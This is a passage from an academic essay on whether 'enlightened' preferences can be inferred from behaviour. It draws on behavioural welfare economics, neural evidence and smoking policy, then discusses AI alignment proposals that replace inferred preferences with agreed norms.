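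This view doesn't make preferences arbitrary. Hardly anyone who understood her electricity bill would come to prefer paying more for the same electricity. When almost every reasonable way of thinking about a choice leads to the same result, an observer can predict that result and treat it as the person's enlightened preference. If reasonable ways of thinking lead to different results, there is no single enlightened preference yet to infer, although the observer may be able to predict what the person would prefer after a particular process. Deliberative polls, for instance, show what people think after one such process.

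*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues for this view in the context of AI, holding that people construct their preferences during choice and interaction. Suppose one AI system helps Maria think about where to live by asking about her friends, and another asks about her career. She might sincerely decide on the village after the first conversation and the city after the second. If she had no preference beforehand, neither system has inferred her preference incorrectly, and more records of her past choices wouldn't show which conversation she should have had.

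## Is an inferred enlightened preference still grounded in behaviour?

Suppose a shopper has bought a branded painkiller every month for years, and an analyst concludes that she would rather have the generic. Every purchase seems to be evidence against his conclusion. He may still be right, but if he claims to have inferred this preference from her behaviour, he should be able to explain how her behaviour supports it.

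### Three meanings of "grounded"

His conclusion is *responsive* to her behaviour if he would have concluded something else had she chosen differently. It is *predictive* if it correctly predicts what she chooses once she has the information she lacked. It is *acceptable* to her if she hears it and the reasons for it, and agrees that this is what she wants.

None of these guarantees the others. An analyst who assumes that people always buy what they like least will adjust his conclusions to every purchase he sees and be wrong about nearly everyone. Another analyst, who tells every shopper that she wants the cheapest box without having looked at a single purchase, will predict their choices well if most shoppers switch to the generic once informed. A smoker may agree that she would rather not smoke, read everything about the risks, and still light another cigarette.

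Even a correct prediction doesn't settle what someone wants. If the shopper buys the generic after reading a leaflet about the ingredients, we still need a normative assumption to conclude that the leaflet helped her get what she wants. On Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed account, the same purchase shows that she wants the brand.

Whether someone accepts a conclusion can depend on when we ask. In an example from *Which choices merit deference*, Norah picks an apple over a Snickers bar to eat in a week. A week later, when she can have either immediately, she picks the Snickers. She would probably have agreed at the first choice that she preferred the apple, but might well deny it at the second.

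It also matters how people regard their own inconsistency. The post *Do I contradict myself?* describes someone whose favourite film depends on their mood. They would like more control over their moods but wouldn't want to lose the changes altogether. An analyst who "corrected" their changing film choices would remove something they want to keep.

### The dispute over evidence other than choices

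In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) confine economics to choices. They argue that economic models predict what people choose, not what happens in their brains, so brain scans can't refute the models. When an economist of this kind says that a policy makes someone better off, he means only that she would choose it. He can report that the shopper buys the brand before reading the leaflet and the generic afterwards, but as an economist he has no grounds for calling her earlier purchases mistakes.

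*How mindless is standard economics really?* replies that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because the theory of choice has content that no choice procedure could reveal. For example, economists routinely distinguish the painkiller shoppers' beliefs about a drug from their taste for the brand, though purchases alone can't separate the two.

Bernheim takes a middle position. He wants judgements about welfare to rest on choices, and uses other evidence only to decide which choices to count. He defends this by distinguishing direct judgements, which concern a person's ends, from indirect judgements, which concern the means to them. Shopper A wants relief and wrongly thinks the brand is stronger, so her mistake is in an indirect judgement. Shopper B likes the brand name for its own sake, which is a direct judgement. Bernheim would be willing to overrule A if he had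 clear evidence that she misunderstood her options, but he would defer to B.

Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, thinks this distinction rescues Bernheim from a dilemma. Suppose someone's "true" preference differs from what she chooses. It could be a state of mind she already has, but then everyone who chooses inconsistently would be acting against her own better judgement, which is hard to believe. Or it could be a preference she would have in other circumstances, but then it may reveal little about what she wants now.

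Thoma's solution starts from the person's desires for particular things, such as quick relief, a lower price or a familiar name. She already has these desires, even if she has never combined them into a ranking of painkillers. An analyst can then treat her choices as evidence of which painkiller best serves those desires. Thoma acknowledges that this still allows the analyst to overrule her about means. Someone who thinks we should respect people's choices even when they are wrong about what is good for them may see no reason to treat mistakes about means differently.

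The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, like Rubinstein and Salant, hold that nobody can infer welfare from choices without a theory of how preferences lead to choices. Suppose a fair coin has just landed heads four times. A man will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the next toss is tails, but only 40 cents for one that pays $1 if it is heads. If he cares only about the money, he must think that tails has a 60% chance. Since the real chance is 50%, he would pay 50 cents for either ticket if he were better informed. But perhaps he knows the odds and just enjoys winning on tails. To call his bets a mistake, we have to assume that the coin matters to him only because of the money, which is very plausible but doesn't follow from the bets.

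Gul and Pesendorfer avoid this assumption only by declining to say whether the man is mistaken. Bernheim needs it, or something like it, whenever he discards a choice. Inferring an enlightened preference therefore requires a theory as well as choices, and the harder question is where that theory comes from.

### How analysts' values enter

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev describe each option by its properties, and ask which properties influence the person's choice, which she knows about, and which are relevant to what is better for her. An experiment can show which properties influence her, but the analyst decides which are relevant, and the person may disagree.

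In the example of Smith, the politician with inflated visibility on social media, an analyst may think the manipulation matters because it suggests that Smith can't be trusted. But a voter who learned about it might regard it as ordinary campaigning. If so, the analyst would be wrong to conclude that an informed voter would reject Smith.

The analyst's values also matter when everyone agrees on what the frame is. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. They described the same programmes to one group by the number of lives saved and to another by the number of deaths.

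| Wording | Chose the certain outcome | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 72% (200 people live) | 28% (a one-in-three chance that all 600 live) |
| Deaths | 22% (400 people die) | 78% (a one-in-three chance that nobody dies) |

If the two groups were alike, the wording determined the answers of at least half the people. An analyst can reasonably treat the wording as irrelevant, but to infer what these people would choose without its influence, he must still decide whether they should be cautious or take the gamble, and he can't learn that from their answers.

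Economists have tried to fill such gaps in different ways. Glenn Harrison and Don Ross measure people's risk attitudes with simple laboratory tasks and use the results to judge their insurance choices. They acknowledge that they are treating these measurements as the analyst's prior view of what is good for the person, and they imagine the analyst as a consultant whose client has agreed to take his advice. Kahneman once proposed adding up how good or bad people feel from moment to moment. He would have pursued policies that improved this total even if people didn't say they were happier, so his conclusions didn't have to be acceptable to them or reflect their choices. He later gave more weight to how people remember their lives.

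Lecouteux and Mitrouchev also suspect that economists who study saving and self-control often attribute their own values to the people they study. These economists commonly assume that everyone would like to be more patient.

In *Merely Means Paternalist?*, Thoma (2023) shows how an analyst's values can enter a calculation that looks purely technical. According to prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, give extra weight to losses, and distort probabilities. Some economists fit this theory to a person's choices, remove the extra weight and the distortions, and use what is left to calculate what she should choose. They regard the result as her own preference without its biases.

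Suppose a woman refuses a bet on a fair coin in which she would win $150 or lose $100. If she counts each dollar lost as two, and values money in proportion to its amount otherwise, the bet is worth

½ × 150 − ½ × 2 × 100 = −25

to her. Without the extra weight it is worth +25, so the economist would advise her to accept. That may be good advice if the word "lose" frightened her into refusing. But she may really care more about avoiding a loss than about making a gain of the same size. Thoma points out that two people can make exactly the same choices, and fit the same model, although one cares only about the money and the other also cares about such things as the chance of not making a loss. The correction might help the first but would disregard something that matters to the second.

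Thoma's other objection applies even if the economist has correctly measured how much someone values each outcome. She imagines a Cookie Monster who values every cookie equally but doesn't like taking chances. Suppose he prefers four cookies for certain to an even chance of ten or none, although the gamble would give him five on average. This is consistent with expected utility theory. If four cookies have a utility of 2, ten have a utility of 3 and none has a utility of 0, the certain cookies have a utility of 2 and the gamble has an expected utility of only 1.5. But an economist who measured how much he values each cookie and then maximised the average value would choose the gamble for him, imposing an attitude to risk that rationality doesn't require.

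Some evidence supports the economists. Thoma cites studies in which the values inferred with prospect theory matched people's own judgements of how strongly they preferred one outcome to another. But the studies covered limited kinds of gamble, and one used only gains, so it couldn't test whether extra weight on losses is a bias. She calls such interpretations "essentially contestable", a term from Ben McQuillin and Robert Sugden. An analyst could resolve some of these disputes by talking to the person, but this kind of correction is meant for cases where that isn't possible.

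Sugden would avoid the problem by having economists address citizens instead of a government planner. In his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, he wants economists to show each citizen that a proposed arrangement is in her interests as she sees them. The main test is then whether citizens find the arrangement acceptable. But Sugden asks them to accept rules and opportunities, and doesn't try to infer what they would want if they were better informed.

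### Can brain data or psychology supply the missing theory?

If two theories fit all of someone's choices, we might naturally look for evidence in her brain. In *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Zhu (2026) works out when such evidence could help.

The best-known evidence concerns dopamine neurons, which seem to respond to surprises. In the notation used earlier for choices with later effects, the surprise when someone moves from situation s to situation s' is

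δ = r + βV(s') − V(s)

This is the reward she gets, plus the discounted value of her new situation, minus the value she expected. In experiments, an unexpected reward produces a burst of activity in these neurons. Once the animal learns that a signal precedes the reward, the burst comes at the signal instead. If the reward then fails to arrive, activity dips.

Zhu proves that brain measurements can distinguish two theories that fit the same choices if and only if the theories predict different patterns of measurement for those choices. The proof assumes, among other things, that the two theories concern the same environment and that researchers have decided in advance which kinds of relation to allow between brain activity and quantities such as δ. If both theories predict the same measurements, scanning more people won't help. If researchers know only that a bigger surprise produces a stronger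 signal, but not how much stronger, they can distinguish only theories that rank the surprises differently.

In principle, a scanner could therefore tell shopper A from shopper B. Suppose each takes a generic tablet from its own box, and it works as well as the brand. A expected less, so her brain should register a pleasant surprise. B knew that the drug was the same, so hers shouldn't. (It would be a good deal cheaper to ask them what they expect.)

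Zhu's main example is smoking. According to the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, a smoker may have weighed the pleasure against the future harm and chosen the plan that was best for her. According to Bernheim and Rangel, sights and smells associated with smoking can trigger a choice she wouldn't otherwise make. Zhu argues that both theories can explain the same pattern of taking up smoking, response to expected price rises, and expressed wish to stop. The theories imply different surprise signals in the brain. But existing brain studies mostly record people looking at pictures of things like cigarettes, not deciding whether to buy them, so researchers can't yet use these studies to choose between the theories.

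Suppose that better studies one day show that the second theory is right. In Zhu's version, someone acts on a mixture of long-run and short-run concerns:

U = λu_L + (1 − λ)u_S

where λ is the weight on the long-run concerns. Let a cigarette be worth −2 to a smoker in the long run and +3 in the short run. With λ at 0.7, smoking is worth −0.5 to her and she doesn't smoke. When she smells smoke, λ falls to 0.4, smoking is worth +1, and she lights up. A policy that keeps the smell away saves her 2 units for each cigarette if we judge by her long-run concerns, but costs her 3 if we judge by her short-run ones.

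Her choices and brain activity depend on λ, u_L and u_S, but not on which of them an analyst decides to call her welfare. Zhu proves that, as a result, no amount of choice or brain data can identify which standard to use.

Governments have to choose a standard anyway. The UK's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026 stops shops from selling tobacco to people born after a certain date, even once they are adults. The official assessment judged the policy by its effect on health, and valued each year of healthy life at £70,000. It used no brain measurements. Zhu thinks such measurements could have strengthened the case that young people smoke in response to cues rather than as part of a considered plan, but couldn't have shown that health was the right standard.

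Psychology has the same limits. It can explain why Joe's choice between cake and fruit depends on the display, which draws his attention to some features of the food and away from others. But the same explanation covers both choices, so it gives us no reason to call one an error and the other his real preference. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev add that psychologists have documented many separate biases but have no unified theory from which an analyst could derive which choices are mistakes.

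### How the methods fare

The table applies the three meanings of "grounded" to methods that take different approaches to people's mistakes.

| Method | Responsive to her choices? | Predictive of her informed choices? | Acceptable to her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working backwards from a known error | Yes, unless the error hides her ranking | An analyst can often check | Probably |
| Bernheim and Rangel's rule | Only to the choices the analyst trusts | Yes, if she made those choices with the information | Depends on why he discarded the others |
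| Estimating informed voters' opinions by regression | Hardly at all | Researchers can check for groups | Nobody asks her |
| Inferring impatience and then removing it | Yes | Researchers can check only in part | Depends on when they ask |
| Finding the nearest consistent ranking | Yes, but it may give several answers | It makes no such prediction | She may have to choose one |

Working backwards from a known error is effective when the error is simple. An analyst can infer what the online shopper would choose if she looked past the first page of results, then check by putting all the products on one page. She will probably accept his explanation, since few people want page breaks to guide their choices. But the method can't show whether the employee who always accepts the default wants a pension.

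The choices an analyst discards don't affect the ranking under Bernheim and Rangel's rule. If a shopper buys the generic when a card listing the ingredients is up, and the analyst trusts only those choices, he would rank the generic first even if she bought the brand a thousand times without the card. She could reject his conclusion by saying that the card embarrassed her into buying the cheaper box, but Bernheim and Rangel wouldn't treat her objection as decisive.

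The regression method for voters is grounded mainly in other people's behaviour. In the imaginary survey about the driving charge, the model predicted that 20% of the 400 town residents who failed the quiz would support the charge if informed. If all 400 had given the opposite answer, the prediction would still have been 20%, because it came entirely from the town residents who passed. If an election used this model, as in Ahlstrom-Vij's modelled democracy, each ballot from those 400 residents would count as a fifth of a vote for the charge, whatever the voter had written on it. A more complicated model would give a person's own opinion some influence, but usually very little.

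The method may still be predictive. Sturgis's comparison with deliberative polls is some evidence that it works for groups. It gives much less assurance to an individual voter who wants to know why the model assigns her a preference she doesn't hold.

Evans and colleagues' machine would have reached a different conclusion about the diner tempted by donuts if she had taken a different route. Their model predicts that she will take a detour once she foresees the temptation, and researchers could check whether real diners do. But if she is already at the door of the donut shop, she goes in, however much she knows. Researchers can't check the prediction that she would walk past if she were more patient, because nobody can change only her patience. Like Norah, she might accept the machine's conclusion beforehand and reject it at the door.

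The shopper with circular preferences has three consistent rankings equally close to her own. Pointing out the circle gives her no new information about painkillers, so there is no informed choice to predict. If she settled on one of the rankings, she would be forming a preference rather than confirming one the analyst had found.

### Replacing inferred preferences with agreed norms

Some AI researchers think machines shouldn't try to satisfy inferred preferences, which would be a considerable change. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a substitute. Their sample may exaggerate how common this reliance is, because they found the papers by following citations to four influential ones, at least three of which are about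 learning from human preferences or feedback.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI system should follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects have agreed on. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does. Preferences would still be useful evidence of people's values, but satisfying them would no longer be the goal.

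Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that companies already do something like this. When people rate a chatbot's answers for training, they usually judge which answer is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they would like for themselves. The system therefore learns a standard for assistants from these ratings, even though engineers call them preferences.

On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. If two options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice and doesn't pretend to know which is better. It lets her values change without manipulating her, and it won't harm other people on her behalf.

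This approach works well in the pharmacy. An assistant could tell both A and B that the two boxes contain the same drug, and A would take the generic and B the brand. It wouldn't need to know beforehand which of them had the false belief. If a woman reaches for a glass of bleach, a robot can tell her what is in it without first working out whether she thinks it is water.

The assistant would still have to infer something, because it has to decide which facts to mention, and a shopper who hears about the placebo experiments may choose differently from one who hears only about the ingredients. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant must learn each user's preferences, but treat this as separate from learning how to help given those preferences. They also accept that informed preferences are a partial solution when people change their minds because they have learned something. They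 doubt that the idea helps when someone's values change through drift, a deliberate decision or an oppressive environment, because the new preferences may be no better informed than the old ones. In those cases, a norm against manipulation requires someone to decide which changes are legitimate, and they concede that it isn't obvious how to do so.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a system that can write copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, but a fair agreement could give the copyright holders a veto. If the parties haven't negotiated, an AI could follow the norms they would agree to. But this hypothetical agreement is a lot like an enlightened preference. To infer it, someone has to decide who takes part, what they know and what makes the terms fair. We can then ask whether different behaviour would have led to different norms, whether the parties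 would agree if they met, and whether they accept the result.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests that AI systems should approximate what the parties would agree on, since working out the full answer often takes too many resources. The approximation needs a target, and the paper mentions several candidates, including the solution that nobody could reasonably reject and the one with the greatest total benefit. These can lead to different norms, so choosing between them is again a matter of values.

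*Position* (2026) questions whether agreement is a good enough standard. If the people negotiating have bad values, the procedure may endorse them, so the paper proposes a minimum standard that isn't open to negotiation. But *Against Coercion* (2026) points out that even experts in ethics don't agree on any list of values, so it may be hard to say what the minimum should contain.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply to such worries that people can agree on a few norms more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. A and B want different painkillers, but they can both accept the norm that an assistant should tell them what is in the box. They add that where a system affects only its own user, people don't even need to agree, because each person can have a system that follows her own goals. This is a good reply, and the main reason to think their proposal reduces the difficulty as well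 as moving it.

That norm doesn't help when the person can't listen. If an assistant has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, people might well agree that it should choose what she would want if she understood her options. To do that, it would have to infer her enlightened preference from whatever she had said and done before.
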